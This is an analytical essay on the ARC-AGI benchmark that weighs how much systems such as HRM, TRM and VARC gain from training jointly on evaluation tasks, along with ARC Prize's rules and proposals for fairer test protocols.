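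mvakde did run the single-task version of his transformer. It scored 44% when it trained on everything together and 20% when it trained on each task separately. A critic could take the difference of 24 points as the cross-task gain, and conclude that more than half of the score came from the rest of the test. But the single-task run lost the training tasks as well as the other evaluation tasks. A two-by-two table shows the problem:

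| | With other evaluation tasks | Without other evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **With training tasks** | HRM 41%, small transformer 44% | Not measured |
| **Without training tasks** | HRM 31% | HRM about 21% (a guess), small transformer 20%, CompressARC 20% |

Everyone agrees that a system may use the training tasks, so the most important comparison is between the two cells in the top row, but neither experiment filled the right-hand one. HRM's two runs fill the left-hand cells, and the difference between them measures the combined value of the training tasks and ConceptARC. The small transformer's two runs fill opposite corners, so the difference between them mixes the row and column effects.

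### One system with all four cells filled

Hu and colleagues compared training VARC at test time on each evaluation task separately with training it on all of them jointly. They did this both with and without earlier training on the training tasks. With the earlier training, VARC scored 54.5% with separate test-time training and 44.8% with joint training. Without it, the scores were 26.4% with separate training and 29.1% with joint training.

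Using other tasks at test time raised the score by about 3 points for a network with no prior training and lowered it by 10 for one already trained on the training tasks. The gain is 11 tasks out of 400, which could easily be chance. The loss is 39 tasks, which is much less likely to be chance. Hu and colleagues found the loss surprising because the joint version has more information.

VARC also shows how misleading the comparison between opposite corners can be. Someone who had run only those two versions would have seen a rise of 18 points and might have credited it to joint training:

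```
add the training tasks            26.4 → 54.5    +28.1
then add other evaluation tasks   54.5 → 44.8     −9.7

-----
both changes together             26.4 → 44.8    +18.4
```

The training tasks supplied the whole improvement, and joint training took some of it away.

These results may not carry over to HRM or the small transformer. VARC trains on the training tasks first and the evaluation tasks afterwards, and Hu and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that too much joint training on the evaluation tasks made it forget what it had learned earlier. If they are right, HRM should forget less, because it trains on both kinds of task throughout a single run.

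VARC also had far more material from the training tasks, which left it less to learn from the other tasks. Its generated examples brought the total to about 400,000 pairs before augmentation. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) counts 3,988 starting pairs for HRM and TRM, including those from ConceptARC and the evaluation tasks.

### An estimate for TRM

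TRM is closer to the systems in dispute, and a recent experiment provides most of the measurement missing for it. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) made TRM adapt to each evaluation task separately, as VARC does. They tried 20 combinations of training before and during the test to find out how the amount of training affects the score.

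TRM's best score was 19.63% with no training before the test and 37.50% with earlier training on the demonstration pairs of the training tasks. The original joint version scored 44.6%, about 7 points higher.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also tested a version that is slightly fairer to compare with the original than the best combination is. It used TRM's usual number of variants and gave each pair the usual amount of practice, both before and during the test. It scored 35.75%, so the gap is about 9 points.

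Both figures are only rough estimates of the cross-task gain. The original TRM also trained on ConceptARC and on the solved test pairs of the training tasks, which probably inflates the gap. It trained on all its tasks in one run, whereas the separate version trained on the training tasks first. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each combination only once, so they warn against reading much into small differences.

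| System | Neither | Training tasks only | Other evaluation tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | About 21% (a guess) | Not measured | 31% | 41% |
| Small transformer | 20% | Not measured | Not measured | 44% |
| TRM | 19.6% | 35.8% to 37.5% | Not measured | 44.6% |
| VARC | 26.4% | 54.5% | 29.1% | 44.8% |

TRM's result makes ARC Prize's guess for HRM look reasonable, since the two systems are closely related and TRM alone scored about 20%. TRM's rise from about 20% to about 45% is almost the same as the small transformer's 24-point rise, and roughly two thirds of TRM's rise comes from the training tasks. If the small transformer's rise divides similarly, its cross-task gain would be around 8 points. That is an inference from a different network, and mvakde could check it by training on the 400 training tasks and one evaluation task at a time.

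### How much practice counts as equal

A comparison "with everything else equal" must also equalise the amount of training, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck counted the pairs a network practises on, including repeats and augmented copies. With no earlier training and VARC's usual amount of practice on each task, VARC scored 26.12%, almost exactly what Hu and colleagues had found. With about 20 times as much practice and more variants, it scored 35.50%. The same change raised TRM's score from 2.38% to 19.63%.

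None of these runs used any other task, so a score for "one task alone" depends partly on how long one chooses to train. mvakde reports his single-task score but not how much training each task received. If each task received less than in the joint run, that explains part of the 24-point difference.

Neri and colleagues jointly trained HRM, TRM and a related network on the usual collection of tasks, including the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, but they used a single graphics processor and trained for much less time than the original developers did. All three networks solved almost no tasks. Training on other tasks evidently helps a network little if it hasn't trained long enough to make use of them.

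### Where joint training helps and where it hurts

One clear benefit of joint training is speed. McGovern trained a network on 1, 8 and 120 tasks and found that it seemed able to reach similar performance each time, but training on many tasks together took less computation. He also tried splitting the tasks of an adaptation run into separate batches, which was slower and didn't materially improve the result. He reported these trials informally, but they suggest that the tasks share something a network can learn once and reuse. As he points out, the network could be reusing something as basic as how grid sizes and colours work, and not the rules themselves.

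Under a time limit, faster training can raise a score. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's most heavily trained version of TRM took about 23 minutes to train separately on each task, using an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the 240 hidden tasks in the 2025 contest would take about 92 hours. The contest allowed 12 hours on four L4 processors, which are slower. An entrant who trained on each task separately would have to cut the training drastically, and TRM's score depends heavily on how much training it gets.

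*How to Train Your HRM* found that fine-tuning on all the tasks, training and evaluation together, worked best when computation during the test was limited. A system should spend most of that computation on shared fine-tuning and the rest on a specialised model for each task, typically in a ratio of at least two to one. Training before the test gave an early advantage that didn't always last. The best mixture included the training tasks, which fits the suspicion that VARC did badly in joint training because it was no longer being trained on them.

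Results for language models differ. Akyürek and colleagues compared a separate adapter for each task with one shared adapter on 80 evaluation tasks, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The shared adapter solved 22 tasks instead of 29, a relative drop of 24%, or about 9 percentage points. This model, like VARC, had already trained on ARC-like tasks, in its case synthetic ones, so training the same weights on many new tasks could degrade what it had learned.

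This comparison may be biased, because Akyürek and colleagues had chosen settings such as the learning rate on the same 80 tasks. If they chose those settings for separate adapters, the shared adapter may have needed different settings. On the language problems where sharing did help, training on logic puzzles with five objects improved the results on puzzles with three and didn't harm an unrelated task about sorting words.

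So far, joint training has helped small networks that start from random weights and have limited time, but it has hurt networks that start with useful knowledge and then train only on the evaluation tasks. McGovern's TRM is a partial exception. It started with knowledge of the public tasks and trained jointly on the hidden ones, and splitting the hidden tasks up did not materially improve its results.

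### Changes that leave access the same

A difference of 7 to 9 points is modest by the standards of ARC research. Developers have changed scores by more than that without giving their systems any additional tasks:

| System | Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | Revise the first draft once instead of never | Up 13 points |
| HRM | Replace its two modules with a plain transformer | Down about 5 points |
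| TRM | Vote over 1,000 variants instead of answering once | From 29.25% to 40% |
| VARC | Add design features for images, such as movable and resizable grids | From 26.8% to 54.5% |
| VARC | Vote over many views instead of using one | From 35.9% to 49.8% |
| Small transformer | Replace its three coordinates with ordinary positions | From 44% to 24% |

The results for TRM's voting and VARC's voting count only one attempt per test input, so they aren't directly comparable with the other scores.

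Because design matters this much, comparing two different systems can't isolate the value of joint training. VARC beats TRM by 10 points with less access, and the small transformer beats CompressARC by 24 points with more access, but neither gap shows what effect access has.

As a baseline in the original HRM paper, Wang and colleagues replaced HRM with a plain transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training setup, including all 960 tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, the transformer only matched CompressARC, which learns from one task at a time. ARC Prize later tested a plain transformer but kept the loop that revises each draft, and that transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. Both transformers had access to the other tasks, but the first made poor use of them.

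### Giving TRM the wrong identifier

TRM's score fell from 40% to 0% when Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it blank or wrong identifiers, the largest drop in any of these experiments. The drop does not by itself prove that TRM had memorised the test and was looking up each answer.

But because the identifier is TRM's only information about which rule to apply, swapping it is like showing a person the grid with the 4 and the 6 next to the demonstration pairs of a task about symmetry. The person would complete a symmetrical pattern and get the answer wrong, but nobody would conclude that they had memorised the falling-cells answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues themselves say the result doesn't imply leaked labels in the usual sense.

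The experiment confirms that TRM can't work out a rule from the test input alone, but it doesn't measure how much training on other tasks helps. A TRM trained only on the falling-cells task would presumably also fail with a meaningless identifier, even though no other evaluation task had helped it.

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that TRM works like a "neural hash map", where the identifier retrieves a stored program for the task and the small network runs it. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because they looked at TRM's answers and not at the contents of its table of identifiers. The table is large enough to store a lot.

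Other experiments complicate the idea that the network is a general interpreter that can run any program it is given. To handle new tasks, McGovern had to retrain the network as well as add rows to the table, whereas a general interpreter would need only the new rows. He also found that TRM's rows for rotated and recoloured versions of the same task were about as different from one another as the rows for unrelated tasks.

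VARC seems to organise its tasks better. When Hu and colleagues mapped the embeddings of the 400 training tasks, they found some related tasks close together, including two about colouring a pattern and two about combining grids with logical operations. According to Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, Embed-TTT, a later system built on VARC, solves a significant fraction of tasks by training only a new embedding. In those cases the network must have learned what it needed from the training tasks, because the rest of it stays fixed during the test. This is direct evidence that the training tasks already cover much of what the evaluation tasks require.

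mvakde carried out a gentler version of the identifier test. He removed the task embeddings from his transformer and trained it again without them, and the score fell from 44% to 24%. His transformer sees one pair at a time, so without an embedding it has to recognise the task from the input grid. It could apparently do this for many tasks, perhaps because their grids have a distinctive look. The falling-cells task would be difficult to recognise in this way, since a few coloured cells on an empty background could belong to almost any task.

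TRM had learned to rely on identifiers before it received false ones, whereas the small transformer never had them and so could learn to use other clues. TRM's 0% therefore doesn't show that its grids contain no useful clues, and a TRM trained without identifiers might score well above zero.

### Scores on hidden tasks

Some of HRM's drop on ARC-AGI-1, from 41% on the 400 public evaluation tasks to 32% on the 100 semi-private ones, could be luck, because a set of 100 tasks might happen to contain more or fewer tasks that suit HRM. If each set is a random sample from the same pool, the standard error of the difference is:

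```
√( 0.41 × 0.59 / 400  +  0.32 × 0.68 / 100 )  ≈  0.053
```

The expected chance variation is therefore about 5 points, and the drop of 9 is 1.7 times as large. If HRM were equally good on both sets, a difference at least this big would occur about one time in eleven. The 95% range for the true drop runs from about −1 to 19 points, so the result rules out a complete collapse but is compatible with anything from no drop to a serious one. The two sets were also not matched for difficulty, which makes the drop even harder to interpret.

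Akyürek and colleagues saw a larger drop, although they adapted to each task separately. Their best combination of systems scored 61.9% on the public set and 47.5% on the semi-private one. This 14-point difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. They suggest that the semi-private tasks differ more from the material their system had learned from. A drop like this therefore isn't a sign of joint training.

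A good score on hidden tasks doesn't rule out a cross-task gain. When ARC Prize tested HRM on the semi-private set, the system trained on the demonstration pairs of all the hidden tasks together, just as it had with the public ones. The test could therefore show whether HRM's developers had fitted their design to the public tasks, but not how much the hidden tasks helped each other. The hidden batch was also only a quarter the size of the public one. If HRM does benefit from having many evaluation tasks, the smaller batch may have caused part of the drop in score.

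The scores usually quoted for TRM are from public tasks. ARC Prize gave about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 when it awarded TRM a prize, which match the 44.6% and 7.8% in the original paper. McGovern's adapted version scored 6.67% on the hidden, semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The network he started from had scored 10% on the public tasks after its much longer initial training, so the two scores come from different procedures.

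McGovern's repeated submissions show how imprecise such low scores are. He entered the same pretrained network several times with minor changes, and the results ranged from 3.33% to 6.67%, or from four to eight of the 120 tasks solved.

mvakde's 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 are both public scores too. Matching TRM on the private set, as Vakde says his transformer roughly does, would be a good sign that he hasn't simply fitted it to the public tasks. But if TRM's own result can double between submissions, a similar result for the transformer leaves plenty of room for a real difference between them.

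### How tuning can raise a score without training

A public score can be too high even if no evaluation grid enters the training data. Suppose a developer builds two versions of a network, one that tends to move coloured cells separately and one that tends to move the whole picture in one piece. The developer tests both on the public set, where separate movement happens to be right slightly more often, and keeps the first version. The test outputs influenced that choice because they were used to score both versions, even though the network never trained on them. The chosen version would do worse on a hidden set where whole-picture movement is more common.

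Choosing the best of many versions also inflates the score through luck. If 20 designs would each solve 40% of an unlimited supply of ARC tasks, chance would typically move each design's score on a set of 400 up or down by about 2.4 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 4.5 points above its true level on average, and a developer who publishes it will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

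Real versions of a network tend to solve many of the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller. If all the designs share three quarters of the chance variation, the expected advantage of the best one falls to about 2.3 points. But the tasks a single design solves can vary quite a lot between runs. mvakde's transformer solved 55% of tasks in at least one of several runs, compared with 44% in the run he reported.

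Systems that adapt to each task separately have the same problem. In Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's study, the pretrained versions of TRM scored between 28% and 37.5%. Some of those differences are real, but the top-scoring version was probably also lucky. CompressARC's developers reduced the risk by using the training tasks to guide their design.

Hidden tasks protect against this kind of selection only while developers can't repeatedly use scores on those tasks to choose between entries. The 2025 contest received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, or about ten per team, according to Chollet and colleagues. Each team could see its entries' scores on the semi-private set and keep the best entry, which is the same selection process on a smaller set of tasks.

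Comparing scores on ARC-AGI-2's public and semi-private sets should show how much tuning has inflated the public scores, because the benchmark's designers matched the two sets for difficulty. McGovern says that systems generally get remarkably similar scores on both, which suggests that the inflation is usually small. The small networks in this dispute score too low for the comparison to measure any inflation reliably. HRM scored 5% on the public set and 2% on the semi-private set, a difference of three or four tasks with a standard error of nearly three tasks.

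## How the ARC Prize Foundation has ruled

The ARC Prize Foundation has tested and rewarded systems that train on the demonstration pairs of evaluation tasks, but the testing policy and general contest rules on its website don't mention the practice. Readers have to infer its position from how it runs its tests, what it wrote about HRM and which systems it has given prizes to.

### The contest rules

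Entrants to the yearly contest upload a program to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle gives the program all the hidden tasks at once and sends the entrant only a total score. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program without neural networks that processes all 240 hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in under five minutes on the contest's hardware. Those 240 tasks are the semi-private and private sets combined, so a network that trains on them jointly during the contest can learn from twice as many tasks as the private set contains.

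| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 |
| Hardware and time | One P100 processor, 12 hours | Four L4 processors, 12 hours | The same for ARC-AGI-2; one RTX PRO 6000 and nine hours for ARC-AGI-3 |
| Internet access | No | No | No |
| When a team must publish its code | Before it can claim a prize | Before it sees its final score | Before it sees its final score |

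Under the 2024 rules, MindsAI could keep its code private and still finish with the highest score, but it could not win a prize. For 2025, Chollet and colleagues required teams to publish their code first, and changed how Kaggle reports scores so that they would reveal less about the hidden tasks. ARC Prize kept the publication requirement for 2026. None of these rules requires a program to answer one task before it reads the next. But they leave prizes to the Foundation's "sole discretion", so it could refuse one to a jointly trained system without a new rule.

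Test-time training produced the winning scores in 2024 and 2025. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training and a large amount of synthetic data. Chollet and colleagues praised the technique after the 2024 contest, but they described it as making a separate variant of a model for each task, so their praise doesn't necessarily extend to one network that trains on every task.

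### The verdict on HRM

The Foundation considered joint training in August 2025, when it tested HRM, and its response suggests that it did not regard the method as cheating. It wrote that training on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs "does not imply any data leakage", because HRM never trains on those tasks' test pairs. It also published HRM's scores on the hidden tasks as official, verified results and called 32% on ARC-AGI-1 impressive for such a small model.

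ARC Prize's criticism concerned what deserved credit for HRM's performance. HRM's developers had stressed its brain-inspired design, but ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from memorising the rules that solve the specific tasks in the evaluation. This conclusion partly helps HRM against the charge of cheating, because the more of its score comes from each task's own demonstration pairs, which every solver may use, the less comes from other tasks' pairs, whose use is disputed. However, ARC Prize's experiment could not fully separate the two contributions.

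In the analysis, ARC Prize also hypothesized that HRM's approach "will not generalize," because its rule stays implicit in its weights rather than becoming an explicit program. The same reasoning would count against any system that predicts grids directly, including CompressARC and VARC, which keep the tasks separate, so it isn't a ruling on joint training.

ARC Prize also didn't specify what HRM would fail to generalise to. It may have meant tasks that arrive after training, or problems outside ARC. It can't have meant hidden ARC tasks in general, because HRM had just solved 32 of 100. In the same post, ARC Prize listed as open questions how far HRM generalises beyond its training data and whether anyone could fine-tune it on new data. McGovern later fine-tuned TRM on new data.

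### A first prize for TRM

ARC Prize published its 2025 results on 5 December, according to its blog index. First prize for papers, worth $50,000, went to TRM, which uses the evaluation tasks in the same way as HRM. Second prize went to SOAR, which fine-tunes a language model on its own attempts to write programs. Third prize went to CompressARC, which learns from one task at a time. VARC and McGovern's version of TRM received honourable mentions.

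The judges scored each paper from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria: accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty. Universality meant whether the method would work on similar problems beyond the contest. No criterion concerned which tasks a system had trained on, so a paper could win for a promising idea even if its system's benchmark score was hard to compare with others.

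The prize is still good evidence that the Foundation doesn't regard joint training as cheating. Less than four months earlier, it had published a description of exactly how HRM used the evaluation tasks. But Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest describes HRM and TRM as networks that start from scratch on a specific task, "using only examples of that task". This is true of CompressARC but not of HRM or TRM. The phrase may be loose shorthand, since several of the people who wrote the report also run the Foundation, which had analysed HRM. Even so, it leaves some doubt about whether the judges knowingly accepted joint training or overlooked it.

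### Who must not know the test

A critic of joint training could quote the principle in ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". "Test taker" could mean either the program or the people who designed it.

Suppose the principle refers to the program. HRM then breaks it only if each task counts as a separate test. Before HRM answers the falling-cells task, it has trained on the demonstration pairs of every other task in the set, so in one sense it has already been trained on the test. But it starts with random weights and is given the hidden tasks only once the test has begun.

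If the test taker is the designer, a run on hidden tasks doesn't break the rule, because HRM's developers never saw those tasks. The context favours this reading, since the sentence introduces a passage about keeping datasets secret, and ARC Prize's stated reason for secrecy was about what a solution's creators know.

The Foundation's paper on the third version of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), offers some support for both readings. The Foundation wants to exclude systems that people have configured with knowledge of the public tasks, which is a concern about designers. The paper also compares a model under test to a person walking into a testing centre for the first time. It adopts Chollet's term "developer-aware generalization", which he defined in 2019 as handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. A jointly trained network satisfies the requirement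 of no prior exposure if "before" means before the batch arrives.

Another sentence in the policy is harder to reconcile with joint training. ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for everyone, human or machine, so that nobody benefits from "additional information, context, strategy, or answers". But it tests commercial language models and specialised programs differently. When it tests a commercial language model on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, the model receives a task and returns a grid. ARC Prize calls its approach "stateless", which normally means that nothing carries over between requests. When it tests a specialised program, staff open the developer's notebook, swap in the hidden dataset and run the whole notebook, so the program can read every task.

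Access to the other tasks is additional information in any ordinary sense. But the Foundation's own procedure provides that access, so it would be unfair to blame developers for using it.

The policy's submission rules limit time and money but don't specify how a program should divide its training among tasks. A run must take under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000, but developers can spend any amount on training beforehand. The Foundation applies these limits flexibly. It accepted HRM's overlong run on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes a run that cost $48,090, although the policy caps semi-private runs at $10,000.

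ARC Prize also threatens sanctions for "targeting our evaluation sets or otherwise manipulating results". After an investigation, it may remove a score, announce publicly that it was invalid and ban the people responsible, permanently if necessary. ARC Prize itself ran HRM's training on the hidden tasks and published the results, so "targeting" can't reasonably mean training inside the official run, even if the word could literally describe any network that trains on evaluation tasks. The threat makes more sense against someone who obtains hidden tasks in advance or tries to extract them through repeated testing.

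### How closely public and hidden scores must agree

ARC Prize compares a submitted system's results on the public and semi-private sets before accepting a new score. The two scores may differ by up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limit is tightest for ARC-AGI-2 because its designers matched the difficulty of the sets most closely.

Matching the difficulty doesn't remove chance, however. Each evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, so a gap of 3 points is 3.6 tasks, and a system fails the check if the two results differ by four. Suppose that a system is equally good on both sets and would solve a share p of an unlimited supply of such tasks. If each set is a random sample, then:

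```
standard error of the gap  =  √( 2 × p × (1 − p) / 120 )

true score     standard error     chance of failing the check
    5%           2.8 points              about 30%
   25%           5.6 points              about 60%
   50%           6.5 points              about 65%
   90%           3.9 points              about 45%
```

An honest system that solves half the tasks would therefore fail about two times in three. The real risk is lower, because sets matched for difficulty vary less than random samples, but it is unlikely to be small. McGovern's repeated entries differed by more than 3 points on the same hidden tasks. ARC Prize uses a single run, so it can't average out such variation.

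A system is much less likely to exceed the 10-point limit for ARC-AGI-1 by chance. With 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks, a system with an underlying success rate of 40% on both sets would exceed it about one time in fifteen. HRM's gap was 9 points, just within the limit.

Chollet and colleagues already used a 10-point limit in 2024 and said they would consider any score outside it overfit. Akyürek and colleagues' system, which adapted to each task separately, had a gap of about 15 points on the 2024 leaderboard, but the organisers kept it there and gave the paper second prize. HRM, which was trained jointly, met the limit.

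The check detects systems that fit the public tasks better than the hidden ones. It can't detect whether learning from some tasks helped a system solve others, because training on tasks jointly can raise both the public and hidden scores.

### Two leaderboards

In November 2025, ARC Prize launched ARC Prize Verified, a programme under which it recognises only scores that it has measured on hidden tasks. It explained that other people select data and prompt models in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. It also recruited academics to oversee its methods.

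The Verified Leaderboard is mainly for commercial models. ARC Prize requires their providers to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with so many customers has to build something generally useful, not just tuned to a benchmark. A small open-source system can get in only if the Foundation selects it for verification. Other systems go on the Community Leaderboard, where developers mostly report their own scores.

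The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains the split by distinguishing two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means preparing for particular public tasks and then being tested on them. Domain-specific overfitting means building a system for ARC as a whole, for example by training it on thousands of imitation tasks or giving it strategies that people devised for the benchmark.

The Foundation had evidence that such preparation can be misleading. It hired researchers to build harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and memory, using three public ARC-AGI-3 games. It then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

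HRM, TRM, VARC and the small transformer all fall under domain-specific overfitting, as does CompressARC, whose layers Liao and Gu designed for ARC. So by 2026 the Foundation's main reservation about these systems was that people had built them for ARC. This reservation applies whether a system trains on one evaluation task or on hundreds.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes both HRM and TRM. Entries must be "general purpose and reproducible", which presumably refers to the method, because a TRM network trained on ARC can't do anything else. The leaderboard shows each system's benchmark, score and cost but has no column for the tasks it trained on during the test, so a reader couldn't tell from the listing that the disputed practice was involved. It also lists TRM's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 under "Public Train", though the score comes from the public evaluation set.

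### What a model may remember in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game, or environment, has several levels, and a player scores well by finishing them in few moves. Since the player learns by acting, its score depends heavily on what it can remember.

At the launch in March 2026, the Foundation said it would report official scores without any harness, but it now uses two. The Standard harness lets a model keep notes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The Foundation says the two "answer different evaluation questions" and reports their results separately.

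The choice makes an enormous difference. In September 2026, as ARC Prize reported, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The better result was also cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000, because the model could reuse its earlier work. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores for the models of November:

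| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Someone who saw only Astra's 100% and Fable's 81.2% would rank them in the wrong order for the Standard harness. The Foundation avoids this by labelling every result. It has no similar label for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 systems that learn from the whole batch. Learning this way changes TRM's score by an estimated 7 to 9 points.

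Memory within a game is like learning from one task's demonstration pairs. Carrying lessons from one game to the next would be the equivalent of joint training. With the Standard harness, notes last "throughout the environment", which suggests that the model loses them when a new game starts. For the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize describes memory between requests and in long conversations, but doesn't say whether any of it carries over to another game.

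Entrants to the Kaggle contest can manage memory themselves. In Frieder's system, agents write confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files, which they can consult once the conversation is too long for the model to read. The system doesn't train weights on the test games. An entry called Vision - Continual Learning v1 goes further and carries its weights across games as well as levels. ARC Prize lists it on the Community Leaderboard with a self-reported 63.1% on the public games, so the Foundation evidently doesn't exclude entries from that leaderboard for doing this.

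People carry lessons between games too. The human testers for *ARC-AGI-3* each played about nine games in a 90-minute session. Every game was new to them, but by the ninth they knew how such games tend to work. Although the Foundation aims to treat humans and machines alike, a model that starts each game with no memory of the others lacks this advantage.

The designers tried to limit how much one game could reveal about another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This excludes near-copies but still allows a lot of overlap. Suppose the falling-cells task and the shelf task both use the rule of separate falling, and that stating the rule takes, say, 200 bits. Stating it twice takes 400 bits, while stating it once and referring back to it takes 210. That is 47.5% shorter, so the two tasks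 would narrowly count as different even though they share almost everything.

### The 2026 results

The Foundation announced the results of ARC Prize 2026 on 4 December. According to Faisal, four teams passed the 85% target on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's best score. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this earned Chen the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The company Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, though nobody claimed that contest's $700,000 Grand Prize.

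Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but doesn't specify whether any of the winners trained on all the hidden tasks together. He also mentions a 76-million-parameter network, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It resembles TRM more than the winning systems built on large language models do, and its score is far above TRM's 7.8%, though on a different set of tasks. Its size and training from scratch don't indicate its access level, because CompressARC also starts from scratch.

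The main rule changes for 2026 concerned prizes. ARC Prize added two awards during the year for the best open-source ARC-AGI-3 entries so far. The Foundation also guaranteed that the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize would go to the best team, even if nobody reached 85%, because 2026 was that contest's last year. The Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether systems can invent new ideas, and plans to launch it in early 2027.

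## What a fair protocol would require

Researchers in few-shot image classification had a similar problem years before HRM. In a few-shot test, a system gets labelled images from classes it has never seen, often one or five for each of five classes, and has to label new ones. Some systems label each new image separately, while others process all the new images together, which can raise the score even though the labels stay hidden.

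### How few-shot researchers handled it

Some systems did this almost by accident, through batch normalisation. This common network component rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread across a batch of images. If the batch contains all the test images, each one slightly changes how the network processes the others. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, tested their method, Reptile, both ways on Mini-ImageNet:

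| Labelled images per class | Reptile, one test image at a time | Reptile, all together | MAML, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

The published scores for MAML, an older method than Reptile, came from processing the test images together. Reptile scored slightly higher than MAML when tested the same way. If Nichol and colleagues had reported only Reptile's scores from the stricter test, which processed each image separately, Reptile would have looked slightly worse than MAML.

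Two years later, *TaskNorm* (Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) argued that papers must label any method that uses other test images. It also showed how easy it is to overestimate how much those images help. With five labelled images per class, MAML scored 59.7% when it processed the test images together and 30.3% when it processed them one at a time (guessing would score 20%). Most of that drop happened because the original network had only learned to work with batches. With a form of normalisation designed for single images, MAML scored 58.7%.

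A batch can also help for reasons that wouldn't hold outside the benchmark. Few-shot tests traditionally contained equal numbers of test images from each class, and a leading method called PT-MAP forced its answers to match. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2022) drew the class proportions at random instead and averaged the results over 10,000 tasks. With five labelled images per class, PT-MAP fell from 85.3% to 67.1%, while SimpleShot, which labels each image separately, stayed at about 80%. The paper's own method used the batch without requiring equal classes and scored 82.5%, so the batch contained useful information, but PT-MAP's lead had depended on the artificially equal classes.

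These methods share information among the test images of one task but, as *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) explains, handle each task independently. The nearest equivalent in ARC is training on the target task's own test inputs, whereas joint training shares information between tasks. At least one few-shot benchmark, Meta-Dataset, forbids transferring any information from one test task to another, according to Bronskill and colleagues. The few-shot numbers therefore can't predict how much joint training helps on ARC, but ARC's organisers could use the same methods to find out.

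### Three conditions

A fair protocol would test the same system in three conditions:

- **Alone.** The system receives one evaluation task, answers it and returns to its original state before the next.
- **In sequence.** The tasks arrive one at a time. The system keeps whatever it has learned, but nobody tells it whether its answers were right, and it can't go back and change them.
- **Jointly.** The system receives all the tasks before it answers any of them.

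As before, let T stand for the solved training tasks, Xᵢ for everything a solver sees of evaluation task i, and Yᵢ for the hidden answer. Aᵢ(…) is the system's answer to task i when it has the material in brackets. The function r equals 1 if either attempt is correct and 0 if neither is. With k tasks, the scores are:

```
alone         S_alone  =  (1/k) × sum over i of  r( Aᵢ(T, Xᵢ), Yᵢ )
in sequence   S_seq    =  (1/k) × sum over i of  r( Aᵢ(T, X₁, …, Xᵢ), Yᵢ )
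jointly       S_joint  =  (1/k) × sum over i of  r( Aᵢ(T, X₁, …, Xₖ), Yᵢ )

cross-task gain          =  S_joint − S_alone
gain from experience     =  S_seq − S_alone
```

In the first condition, a solver can use only pairs A and B to work out how the coloured cells fall. The shelf task can also help in the second condition if it comes earlier, and in the third wherever it comes.

The reset has to cover everything that could carry information, including the network's weights, task embeddings, saved programs, notes and the optimiser's running averages of its recent corrections. Nichol and colleagues restored those averages when they tested Reptile, to keep them from leaking information.

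The sequence condition is closest to how people take tests. A commenter on *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* thought it absurd to object to a system learning during the test, since nobody anaesthetises people after each problem to erase their memory. That is a good argument for letting a system remember earlier tasks, but not for showing it later ones in advance.

### Task order and resets

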